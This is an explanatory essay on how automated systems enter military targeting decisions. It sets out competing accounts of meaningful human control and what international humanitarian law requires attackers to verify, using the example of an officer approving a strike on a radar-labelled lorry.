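# Human oversight of automated engagement decisions: what operators and decision systems can verify

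## How an engagement decision is made and where automation enters

An engagement decision is the decision to use a weapon against a particular person or object. In armed forces, some people collect information about possible targets, others judge what it means, a commander approves the attack and a crew carries it out. Software now does part of this work by combining sensor data, proposing what a detected object is, and searching databases for places to attack. Some weapons also choose their own target after launch. People are still expected to oversee the result. Diplomats and scholars call this meaningful human control, the demand that people have enough information, time and power over a use of force to be responsible for it. The law of war separately obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful. How well people can meet these demands depends on what information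 they receive and how it was processed beforehand.

### From an echo to an attack

A surveillance aircraft can use radar to detect a lorry moving along a road behind a front line. The radar sends out a pulse and measures the echo. Half the delay multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance, so an echo that returns after 200 microseconds comes from 30 kilometres away. The direction of the beam gives a bearing, and a shift in the echo's frequency gives the speed at which the object approaches or recedes, but these measurements don't yet identify the object as a lorry.

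Next, a detection program compares the strength of each echo with a threshold, keeps those that exceed it and permanently discards the rest. A lower threshold catches fainter objects but also lets in more noise. For example, a radar that examines a million cells of ground per scan, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm in each, will report an average of one nonexistent object per scan. This kind of radar also filters out anything stationary, because the ground returns a far stronger echo than any vehicle. The lorry will therefore disappear from the display if it parks.

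One detection is only a dot. To get a track, which is a running estimate of one object's position and motion, a program predicts where the object should be at the next scan, looks for a detection nearby, and moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger when the measurement is precise compared with the prediction. Suppose the program predicts that the lorry is 10,000 metres along the road, the radar measures it at 10,060, and K is 0.3. The track then moves to 10,018. The operator sees a smooth path with a speed and a heading, but that path depends on a guess that successive dots belong to the same vehicle. If two lorries pass each other at a crossroads, the program may swap them, and the display will still show an unbroken line.

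Classification assigns the tracked object to a type. A program or an analyst compares its features (length, speed, shape in a camera image, radio emissions) with those of known types and picks the best match. Rafael's SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, can do this in flight by matching its camera image against characteristics of target types it learned before the strike. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari points out that such matching relies on proxies for the features that matter legally. The resulting label can also omit uncertainty. If the lorry's outline fits a rocket launcher fairly well and a flatbed carrying pipes almost as well, the label passed on may simply be "rocket launcher".

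Identification is the further step of deciding what the object is and whose it is. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into three levels: friend, foe or neutral; the type of platform; and, where possible, intent, which staff may infer from the object's movement relative to friendly forces. The evidence can be a visual sighting, intercepted emissions, or the reply of a transponder that answers coded radio queries. The U.S. Air Force concedes that staff usually cannot directly observe what a target does for the enemy, and that reaching a plausible conclusion about it can take speculation and a good deal of inference. A description of the lorry as a "hostile launcher, preparing to fire" therefore includes inferences that a person or program has added to the measurements.

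A recommendation compares the lorry with other candidate targets and assigns it a priority, a weapon and a unit to deliver that weapon. It usually leaves out the lower-ranked options and why they ranked lower. In the approval step, an officer with the necessary authority weighs the proposal against the rules of engagement, the list of protected sites and the expected harm to civilians. In the engagement step, the order goes to whoever operates the weapon.

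The amount of detail that still reaches that officer varies a lot. The information that American command posts exchange over data links (shared radio networks such as Link 16) includes a target's type, identification and location. Someone who has only this information sees a labelled symbol on a map, but not the rejected echoes, the crossroads or the runner-up classification. The pilot of an armed drone with a camera has much more information. Intercepted speech can lose even more detail than radar data. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a product from Primer that, according to its marketing, filters out music and non-Russian speech, translates the remainder into English and condenses it into bullet points, which an officer then reads without the recording or the original Russian words.

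### Planned attacks and targets that appear during operations

The lorry appeared without warning, but many targets are known in advance, and for those most of the steps in the chain may have taken place months or years before the attack. Military staffs call an attack deliberate when there is time to put the target into a plan. In air operations this is usually the air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to targets for a given day. They call an attack dynamic when the target is identified too late to be included. The U.S. Air Force warns against equating deliberate with fixed targets and dynamic with mobile ones, because planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets and a building can become an urgent target overnight. The service's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) likewise announces a doctrine update that treats dynamic targeting as a process rather than a type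 of mission.

Deliberate targeting is slow, with most American planning cycles taking 72 to 96 hours. An air operations centre usually has five tasking orders at various stages. In NATO's process, as Sari describes it, political guidance first determines which kinds of target forces may attack. Staff then locate candidates, gather information on each, test the supporting intelligence and decide whether the candidate is a lawful military objective. They then nominate and rank those that qualify. This produces a target record, a stored entry that states what a place or object is and why forces may attack it. American records carry identifiers from the basic encyclopedia number system, and the Air Force warns that units that invent their own numbers can cause targeting errors.

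An officer who approves a strike on a recorded target works largely from the conclusions in that record. Sari describes a final stage in the NATO cycle, immediately before engagement, in which the operators must positively identify the object in front of them as the validated target. Italy takes a narrower view in its reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), maintaining that only dynamic targets must always be positively identified at this stage. A planned attack could therefore rest on an earlier identification.

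For dynamic targets American forces use a sequence with six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Soldiers often call it the kill chain.

- **Find.** Sensors working to a collection plan detect something that meets criteria set in advance. The output is a potential target, nothing more.
- **Fix.** Staff point further sensors at it to confirm its identity and to locate it precisely enough for a weapon. They also estimate how long it will remain open to attack.
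- **Track.** Sensors keep continuous watch. If they lose the lorry under a bridge, the staff may have to repeat the fix step and perhaps the find step too, since the vehicle that comes out need not be the one that went in.
- **Target.** Staff choose the effect they want and the weapon, check the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, estimate collateral damage and obtain approval. This can be the longest step.
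- **Engage.** Someone confirms that the target is hostile, and the order goes to the weapon's operator, who must receive and understand it.
- **Assess.** Sensors collect evidence of what the attack did, and the staff decide whether to recommend another.

NATO inserts an "exploit" step before the last one. In practice the steps overlap. An armed drone that detects a vehicle with its own camera can find and fix it almost at once, and its crew may then attack without a lengthy approval process. The whole sequence may have to fit into minutes, and the Air Force acknowledges that this raises the risk of error because it leaves less time for coordination.

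### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

Automation can enter at any of these points, but whether it stops before the choice of target matters a great deal. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. Wood and colleagues date such systems to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees; current ones learn patterns from large volumes of data. Some only process intelligence, others nominate targets, and some, such as the American Maven Smart System, do both. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven combines many data sources into one display on which a commander can pick a target and the means to strike it. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it.

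The human role is usually described in relation to a loop, and a person is "in the loop" when no attack can proceed without that person's decision. Israel's Gospel system is a fielded example, if Israel's account is accurate. It processes drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data to propose buildings and infrastructure as targets, and Israel says a human operator must always approve an attack before the coordinates go to a weapon.

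A person "on the loop" supervises a weapon that can act alone, and can intervene to stop it. The Phalanx gun on American warships works this way in its automatic mode. Its own radar searches for incoming missiles, and the gun tracks them and fires unless the crew orders it to hold. It is designed this way because a missile that skims the sea may leave the crew only seconds to respond.

"Out of the loop" means that nobody takes part between activation and impact. Sari gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli munition that forces can launch into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, detects radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signals and dives on a match. If the radar goes silent, it breaks off the attack. People still do much of the work beforehand, when they decide that active hostile radars are military objectives, compile the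 library and set how close a match must be. The weapon then selects the particular emitter to hit.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets out the official American categories, which correspond fairly closely to the shorthand. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon lets the operator intervene and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable. The directive classes supervised weapons as autonomous but exempts some of them from the senior review it otherwise requires. The exempt weapons include those that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks by firing at objects, not people.

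The directive classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous or autonomous by whether an operator has selected its targets. It counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a model of tank. An operator who sends a weapon to attack any tank of a given model in a valley has therefore not selected a target, and the weapon is autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon may automate almost everything except selection, including detection, tracking, identification, ranking targets already selected and timing the shot. So a description of what a machine does is often not enough to classify it. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* mentions the Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps chose in July 2026 and which automatically detects and tracks drones and aims guns at them. The Bullfrog could fit either category, depending on who or what selects the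 drone.

Control over target selection can also shift from the pilot to the drone during flight. Ukrainian firms sell modules for "last mile" autonomy that let a drone complete its attack after jamming has cut the link to its pilot. If the pilot chose the target before the link was cut, the drone is only carrying out that choice. Otherwise, the drone selects the target itself.

International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The American definitions may change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. No new text seems to have been made public by early October.

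### Authentic, current and true

Wherever the human stands, someone will at some point call the information about the lorry "verified". The word can mean at least three things.

Data are authentic if they come from the stated source and nobody has altered them on the way. Cryptography can test this well. The sender attaches a code computed from the message and a secret key, and the receiver's check fails if an intruder changes even one digit of the coordinates.

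How long data stay current depends on what they describe. A lorry driving at 60 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where a radar detected it ten minutes ago, whereas a year-old position for a bridge is usually still good enough. A building's coordinates stay correct even when its occupants and use change. A recent date on the file does not help much if it records when someone last edited the entry rather than when someone last observed the building.

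Data are true if they describe the world accurately. A report can be authentic and current but still false, as when an aircraft sent it four seconds ago but its classifier mistook an ice-cream van for a rocket launcher. An old record may still be true, and a forged message may happen to identify a real launcher. Cryptographic checks and timestamps therefore can't establish whether a report is true. To verify that a lorry is a launcher, someone has to test the claim against evidence that could disprove it, such as a second look from another angle with a different kind of sensor.

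Engineers use "verification" in another sense. The American directive requires "verification and validation" of weapon hardware and software, meaning tests of whether the system works as intended, but a system that passes all of these tests can still receive a false report.

The officer who has to approve the attack needs to know which claims on the screen an operator can check, against what evidence, and in how many minutes. A second question is what the system can check, since its only information about the road comes from the inputs that are in doubt.

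## What meaningful human control requires

Suppose the officer who must decide about the lorry sees only a symbol on her map, labelled "hostile rocket launcher", and a recommendation to attack. She is rested and well trained, has ten minutes to decide, and may refuse. But she has no camera image, no second sensor and nobody near the road to ask. She approves the attack, and the vehicle does turn out to be a rocket launcher. Campaigners, lawyers and philosophers have proposed several accounts of meaningful human control since 2013, and they differ on whether she exercised it.

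The operator's approval did not make the attack any more likely to be correct. Suppose the software issues 1,000 such recommendations and 50 are wrong. If she approves them all, 5% of the attacks hit something that isn't a launcher. If she refuses one in ten at random, she approves 900, of which about 45 are wrong, so the share is still 5%. She can lower it only with evidence that helps distinguish a launcher from a lorry carrying pipes. If a camera let her catch 40 of the 50 errors but also led her to refuse 50 correct recommendations, she would approve 910 attacks, of which 10, or about 1.1%, would be wrong.

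### The original demand

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. The British government was then assuring parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. Yet in a 2011 doctrine note, the defence ministry had called letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors only "a small technical step", and had considered this legal if the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) replied that someone always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, and that this alone is not sufficient control.

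The group therefore asked for meaningful control over each individual attack. An operator must take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The operator and the planners also need adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, and why a particular object is proposed as a target.

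The officer lacks that last item, because the software gives her a label without a reason. It could easily add one, such as "outline and radio emissions match launcher". She would then know why it proposed the lorry but still be unable to check whether the match was right. Article 36 did not say that she must be able to check this, although its wording on accountability presupposes that somebody assesses the information.

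The group's managing partner later developed the idea with the political scientist Heather Roff. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", has no control in any substantive sense. From there they ask what gives people control over technology in general, and arrive at four elements:

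- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use.
- A person acts while that information is still relevant, and someone or something can intervene in time.
- Identifiable people answer for the result.

Information is accurate only if what the screen shows matches what is on the road. The officer's information happened to be accurate, but if the lorry had been carrying pipes, the same display would have been inaccurate, and she would have lost an element of control without any sign of it. Roff and Moyes write that a user's confidence in information depends on closeness to the source, the source's past reliability, attitudes towards the system, transparency, and whether the user can verify what the system reports. Verification is therefore only one of several grounds for confidence,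 and a good record could apparently be enough without it. They also warn that overconfidence in a system can bias judgement.

Transparency doesn't fill this gap. Roff and Moyes want operators to be able to question a system about its goals and reasoning. The officer could then learn that the software had matched an outline, but that answer would come from the same software and radar data as the label.

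They are stricter about the level at which people must exercise control. In their view, approving a campaign does not give a senior commander control over its attacks, and a weapon may not go on from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. They reason that the more places and hours a single "attack" covers, the less a commander can know about any of them. They concede that nobody has settled in practical terms where one attack ends and another begins.

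### How much information is enough

In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that includes critics of autonomous weapons, proposed a much higher standard, which the officer clearly does not meet. A commander would need full awareness of the target area, the ability to notice and react to any change since the planning stage, time to deliberate, and a way to call off the attack quickly.

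Almost everyone who has used a weapon at a distance has lacked perfect knowledge of the target area and has been unable to recall the weapon once it was launched, according to Horowitz and Scharre (2015) in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. Horowitz and Scharre, then both at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wanted a definition that existing practice could meet. They derived three components from the way soldiers, pilots and ship crews already fight. The first is that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. The second is that operators have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. The third is that the weapon has been designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that they can control it effectively.

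Horowitz and Scharre illustrate what this excludes with a person who sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. That person controls very little. They contrast this with a fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft too far away to see. Everything the pilot knows about the engagement comes from sensors and processors, yet they think the pilot has meaningful control, because the pilot combines the sensor data with other knowledge about the weapon, the possible targets and the situation.

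The officer falls between these two people. A label gives her more information than a bulb would, but nothing else she knows helps her judge whether the label is right, so she can only accept or reject it blindly. Whether she has "sufficient information" depends on how one reads the phrase. If her decision has to be reasonable given what she was told, she may well have enough. If the information has to guarantee that the target is lawful, then the software's accuracy made the attack lawful, and she contributed nothing to that.

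Horowitz and Scharre allow operators to rely on decisions that other people have made, but usefully add that this must not become "blind trust". They don't explain how to tell acceptable reliance from blind trust when the operator is relying on software. One sensible test would be whether the operator could have noticed a problem if the recommendation had been wrong, which the officer could not have done.

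Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) combines the earlier proposals in a framework of five elements: awareness, weaponeering (choosing a weapon and its settings for a given target), control of the context, predictability and accountability. The elements depend on one another. A commander who understands the weapon and the surroundings can choose the weapon sensibly and restrict where it operates. Awareness and these restrictions make the weapon's effects more predictable, and the first four elements together make it fairer to hold the commander to account.

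Kwik lists several ways awareness can fail. Operators may not understand the system, they may trust it too much (automation bias), or they may know too little about the surroundings to intervene correctly. The officer's problem is the last of these. If she knows the software's record, she can predict that about 50 of its next 1,000 recommendations will be wrong, but she can't say whether the one about this lorry is among them.

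### Who in the organisation has to know

All of these accounts are mainly about the person who uses the weapon. Merel Ekelhof doubts that control lies with that person even in ordinary air operations. In *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 post on the International Committee of the Red Cross blog, she follows an F-16 pilot assigned to bomb a military compound. The post comes from a research project that included conversations with more than 50 practitioners.

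Before take-off the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points, an estimate of civilian harm, a recommended mix of weapons and a forecast of cloud and heavy rain at night. The bombs steer by GPS, so the pilot doesn't need to see the target. The pilot loads the coordinates and flies to the area from which the bombs can reach them, the computer suggests a moment for release, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot doesn't gather intelligence about the compound or analyse whether attacking it is lawful. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already done that. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed over many people in the targeting process, and that the question is whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions.

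This is probably the most realistic of the accounts, and it makes the officer's ignorance look fairly normal. But somebody had examined evidence about the pilot's particular compound before takeoff, whereas the officer's lorry appeared a few minutes ago. The intelligence cell may have just forwarded the software's label. The legal adviser may have checked the rules for attacking launchers, assuming this was one, and the commander may have trusted them both. Several people would then have approved the attack based on one radar classification. Distributing control helps only if at least one of them has evidence about this vehicle. Ekelhof herself notes that pilots on dynamic missions get only the information they need to attack effectively, and sometimes don't know what type of target they are attacking.

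Amoroso and Tamburrini regard control at the planning stage as too permissive for this reason. Their 2019 report for ICRAC, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, criticises the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise meaningful control when they plan an operation. They accept planning-stage control, within limits, for objects that planners have located in advance. But it is little use against targets that appear later, and they consider it dangerous where civilians are present or where a weapon circles for a long time while conditions change below.

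According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, human control should prevent a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians, secure the legal conditions for holding someone responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and property. The officer can't do the first, because the only sign of a malfunction would be a wrong label, which would look exactly like a correct one.

They also come closest to requiring that the operator be able to check. They say operators should have access to the sources of information the system handles, in a form people can understand, and an explanation of why the system recommends an action. In 2019 they thought that deep neural networks mostly could not meet these conditions, and they concluded that weapons that fail to meet them are incompatible with meaningful human control.

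Instead of one standard for every weapon, they propose rules that depend on the mission, the place and the way the system works. The rules refer to five levels, adapted from a scheme by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

- **L1:** a person selects the targets and starts any attack.
- **L2:** a program suggests alternative targets and a person chooses among them.
- **L3:** a program selects a target and a person must approve it.
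- **L4:** a program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can override it.
- **L5:** a program selects and attacks on the basis of goals set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

L1 and L2 are the default, and states would have to agree on any exception. L3 could be enough for a planned attack on a known object, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It could also be enough in places such as the high seas or a desert if a person confirms that there are no civilians. L4 could be acceptable for defensive guns such as the Phalanx, but L5 is never acceptable. Features that make a weapon less predictable, including loitering, swarming and learned decision-making, are reasons to require the higher levels of human control.

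The officer is working at L3 against an unplanned target on an ordinary road, so these rules would forbid the arrangement. But moving her up to L2 wouldn't solve much. If the software offered her three labelled symbols and she could check none of them, she would know no more than she does now. The part of this proposal that would help her is access to sources.

### Whether the system responds to the facts

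In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) take a different approach, building on the idea of guidance control from the literature on free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed this idea to explain when people are responsible for what they do. Roughly, people control an action if it results from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone in the grip of a severe mental disorder may act on a desire and still lack this kind of control.

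Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to actions that people carry out through machines, and state two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires that the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that the outcome can always be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who has a proper moral understanding of what the system does.

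They do not think it is enough for a person to be in the loop. That person may be able to influence only a minor part of the process, may lack information or options, or may not understand what the system can do.

Under their theory, it matters what would have happened if the lorry had been carrying pipes. If the software would still have labelled it a launcher and the officer would still have approved, neither was responding to what the lorry actually carried. The attack was then correct only by luck, and it fails the tracking condition even though it destroyed a real launcher. If the software does reliably tell the two apart, the system can meet this part of the condition even though the officer can't tell them apart herself. Tracing might then lead to an engineer or a commander who understood the system's abilities.

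So on this account somebody must have checked the system, but an operator need not be able to check each target. The two philosophers write that the system should respond to human reasons "demonstrably and verifiably" (quoted in Wood, 2026, *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*).

Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, rejects part of the tracking condition. He sets his office thermostat to 72°F. The thermostat can't take into account that a visiting colleague has a medical condition and needs a warmer room, but Wood still controls it, and if he forgets to turn it up, the failure is his. Similarly, a man who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun and uses it with gross negligence. Wood adds that nothing in international law requires weapons to respond to moral reasons.

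This seems right about moral reasons, but the tracking condition also covers facts, and Wood notes that "this object is a tank" can be one of the relevant facts. A thermostat whose thermometer hangs in the wrong room can work exactly as its dial is set and still leave the office cold. The person who set the dial has lost control of the temperature and won't regain it until someone feels the cold or reads another thermometer. The officer depends on her software for facts in the same way.

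### Limits set before launch

Wood argues more broadly that control can be meaningful even when nobody supervises the weapon. He criticizes accounts that require a human decision for each attack, calling them bans in disguise. He argues that they would rule out anti-missile systems that have been in use for decades and, if taken seriously, would also cast doubt on anti-tank mines, fire-and-forget missiles and long-range artillery.

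Instead of supervision, Wood relies on restrictions people impose beforehand. A weapon with one grenade can't bring down a large building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. Deployers choose the area, hour and duration of the search, and set the features a target must have. Following the philosopher Sean Welsh, Wood separates the "policy loop", in which people define these rules, from the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks human control belongs in the policy loop.

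One of his examples is an anti-tank weapon with radar, acoustic and seismic sensors. It can tell tanks from cars but may mistake bulldozers or heavy farm machines for tanks. A responsible commander keeps it away from building sites and farmland, or uses it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. Suppose two heavy farm machines cross the search area every hour by day, and one every hundred hours at night. In a one-hour search, the weapon would encounter an average of two by day and 0.01 at night. Halving the search area or duration would reduce both numbers.

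The commander gets this reduction without seeing any individual target. But someone has to obtain the figure for night traffic and keep it up to date. If the farmers have started harvesting after dark to avoid daytime air attacks, the limit no longer protects them, and the weapon can't detect the mistake because it can't distinguish tractors from tanks. Setting limits in advance reduces the number of facts that someone must check at the moment of attack, but increases the number that must stay true until then. Wood makes a similar point when he says that commanders need more extensive precautions as the distance in space and time grows. He assumes throughout that commanders act in good faith and that the weapon doesn't learn during the mission.

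He and his opponents may also agree more than the charge of a disguised ban suggests. Article 36 called openly for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The same 2013 paper discusses ship-mounted anti-missile systems and reports the argument that these are lawful because operators understand the sensors and control where and for how long the systems work. It criticized British doctrine for giving no guidance on how narrow those limits had to be. Roff and Moyes likewise hold that a wider area and a longer duration make outcomes harder to predict. The remaining dispute is whether any limits are narrow enough to replace a decision about the particular attack.

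An officer using a decision-support system could have less control over her attack than a commander has over a weapon that nobody is watching. The commander who launches Wood's anti-tank weapon knows which features it looks for and which vehicles it confuses. The officer with the labelled symbol may know neither, even though she is formally in the loop.

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* notes that people make decisions throughout a system's life. Developers choose the training data, the learning method and what the operator's screen shows. Commanders set the area, the duration and the permitted kinds of target, and arrange training and testing. Operators guide the system, observe it and end an engagement if something goes wrong. The article argues that operators in some ways have the least control, since they may be tired, overloaded or working with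 a screen that hides uncertainty. It therefore recommends that states specify who exercises judgement, when and how, and that they use the earlier stages to compensate for operators' limits.

That advice is good for errors that someone can anticipate. A developer can measure how often a classifier mistakes flatbeds for launchers and have the screen show the second most likely label. A commander can then decide that the classifier is unfit for a road full of flatbeds. But neither has seen the lorry now being labelled. What they learned about launchers in general may justify trusting the software most of the time, but it cannot show that today's label is correct. A person or another sensor has to obtain evidence about the vehicle itself shortly before the attack.

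### The official formulas

Critics have complained from early on that the phrase "meaningful human control" is vague. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition it "risks being only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that shifts the argument to what "meaningful" means. Article 36 (2016) replied that it had always offered the phrase as a way to structure debate. Roff and Moyes similarly say that the word "meaningful" marks work governments still have to do, and that where they draw the line will be a political choice. They add that just telling states to obey the law is no more precise, since states can stretch a legal term such as "attack" to cover more and more. Amoroso and Tamburrini count the ambiguity as an advantage because it let governments with different positions start talking.

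This defence is fair for a negotiating slogan, but less so for a standard that an officer or weapons designer is supposed to apply. The accounts largely agree on easy cases, and all of them rule out the person with the light bulb. They disagree about an officer who is alert and informed but unable to check, because the answer depends on how one interprets words like "adequate" and "sufficient".

Governments have mostly used terms other than "meaningful human control." The 2012 and 2023 versions of the US directive on autonomy in weapons both require designs that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Horowitz and Scharre list the 2012 version's accompanying requirements, including realistic tests against adaptive adversaries, time limits on operation, protection against tampering, and training. The 2023 version, which Wood quotes, calls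 for systems that trained operators can readily understand, that give transparent feedback on their status, and that have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

These provisions mainly concern the machine. Feedback on system status could show the officer that the radar and the classifier were working normally, but they may well mislabel a lorry while working normally. The word "appropriate" is also deliberately unspecific about the amount of judgement. In 2018 the United States told other governments that no fixed level of human judgement suits every context.

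Those governments were meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. Their expert group agreed in 2018 that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of lethal force, and it has since worked on a draft known as the rolling text. The 2025 version uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". According to Wood, the older phrase probably disappeared because some states had come to see it as too political, but most of the thinking behind it survived. The draft would require the effects of autonomous weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them, and place the weapons under a responsible chain of command.

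Under both formulas, the required human role can vary with the circumstances. The Geneva wording is somewhat stricter because it requires control as well as judgement. The American phrase on its own doesn't rule out a case where someone judges an attack but has no power to change it. The word "traceable" also recalls the tracing condition. But neither formula clearly settles the officer's case. Her superiors could say that her judgement was appropriate to a fleeting target, and the software could produce a detailed explanation of its label, even though all her evidence came from the software. There is a separate dispute about whether the law of war obliges someone to obtain more evidence, and whether people may delegate that legal assessment to a machine.

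The American directive and the Geneva rolling text may both change soon. In June 2026 the president ordered an update of the directive by 3 September, but it apparently has not been issued yet. The rolling text is still a draft without settled legal status, and the convention's next Review Conference is due in November 2026. The Air Force's newer view of dynamic targeting as a process fits Ekelhof's account of control as spread along a chain of people.

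## What the law requires to be verified, and by whom

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, that it has no special protection and that the treaty does not otherwise forbid attacking it. The officer who approved the attack on the lorry could not check the label on her screen. If a drone was available and nobody asked for it, she and the planners probably breached this duty, even though the label correctly identified the lorry as a rocket launcher. They might have fulfilled the duty even if the lorry had been carrying pipes, provided they had done everything feasible to verify the target.

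The drafters meant the duty to verify targets to require effort from attackers. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), one proposed version would have obliged attackers to "ensure" that they had identified their targets as military objectives. Britain objected that an absolute duty was unrealistic, and Belgium argued that the rule should govern the means attackers use rather than the result. The conference settled on the word "feasible" instead.

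### Who must verify, and what

The Protocol binds the states that have ratified it, including Britain, Canada, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but customary law, meaning practice that states accept as legally binding, still applies to them. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* treats both Article 57 and the Protocol's definition of a military objective as customary law that binds the United States.

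Within an armed force, the British manual applies the duty to everyone from commanders-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative, provided that the person has some discretion in how to carry out the attack. Sari regards this as the dominant view today, although Switzerland and Austria argued during the negotiations that only senior commanders could realistically carry out the duty. Under the British approach, the duty would fall on the officer, who was free to refuse, and on the staff who prepared the recommendation.

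These people must verify a legal status that can change. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A rocket launcher qualifies by nature. An ordinary lorry can qualify by use while it carries soldiers to the front, but it loses that status once the enemy stops using it that way.

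The Protocol adds two presumptions. Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Under Article 52(3), an attacker who doubts whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, is contributing to military action must presume that it is not. Read literally, the second presumption covers doubt about how a known kind of object is being used, not the officer's doubt about what kind of object she is looking at. The duty to verify covers her doubt either way.

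### What "feasible" allows

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a different body from ICRAC, promotes and helps to develop international humanitarian law, the law of war. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines feasible precautions as those that are practically possible, given all the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. Attackers may consider the weapons they have available, the danger to a reconnaissance team and other urgent demands on their drones. A precaution that is feasible for a well-equipped air force may therefore not be feasible for a platoon under fire.

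A force can't reduce the duty by organising itself badly, though. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets. By this standard, if a headquarters had a camera over the road but never connected it to the officer's screen, it would have trouble arguing that she couldn't see the lorry. Just Security adds that target data must be reasonably current, a requirement that the planners of the Minab school strike apparently failed to meet.

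The choice of weapon does not excuse an attacker either. The ICRC argues that the rules on precautions may require an attacker to use a slower weapon instead of an autonomous one that strikes too fast for anyone to intervene, if the slower weapon is available and would let a person stop the attack and spare civilians.

Verification continues after someone puts a target on an approved list. The Danish and Norwegian manuals require checks until the attack, and the British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective when the unit moves elsewhere.

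### Four tasks in one duty

Sari divides verification into four tasks. The first is gathering information about the object and its surroundings. Under the Danish manual, this should include several types of information, preferably independent of one another. The second is assessing how reliable that information is, which an international manual on air and missile warfare says includes considering possible enemy disinformation. The third, legal characterisation, is deciding that an object with these features is a military objective. The fourth, individuation, is confirming that the object about to be hit is the one to which the information and the legal conclusion apply.

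Individuation is central to his argument. Rocket launchers are easily shown to be military objectives, but this does not show that the thing on the road is a rocket launcher. The international judges in the *Strugar* case, over the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, insisted on the same distinction. They did not accept a mere assertion that enemy forces might have been somewhere within the walls. They looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

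When a person chooses the target in advance, people can complete all four tasks before launch. Autonomous weapons change this, as Sari shows with the radar-hunting Harpy and the SPICE-250 guided bomb. Ordinarily, the SPICE-250's pilot picks a type of target and assigns a particular target to each bomb. Sari instead imagines such a weapon searching an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows.

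| Task | Harpy | SPICE-250 in Sari's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile a library of hostile radar signals; the weapon searches for emissions | People prepare the target profiles; the weapon searches with its camera |
| Assessing reliability | People set the required match; the weapon tests each signal against it | People set the required match; the weapon tests each object against learned visual features |
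| Legal characterisation | People complete it before launch | People complete it before launch |
| Individuation | The weapon picks out a particular emitter and strikes | The weapon picks out a particular vehicle, ranks it against others and tracks it until impact |

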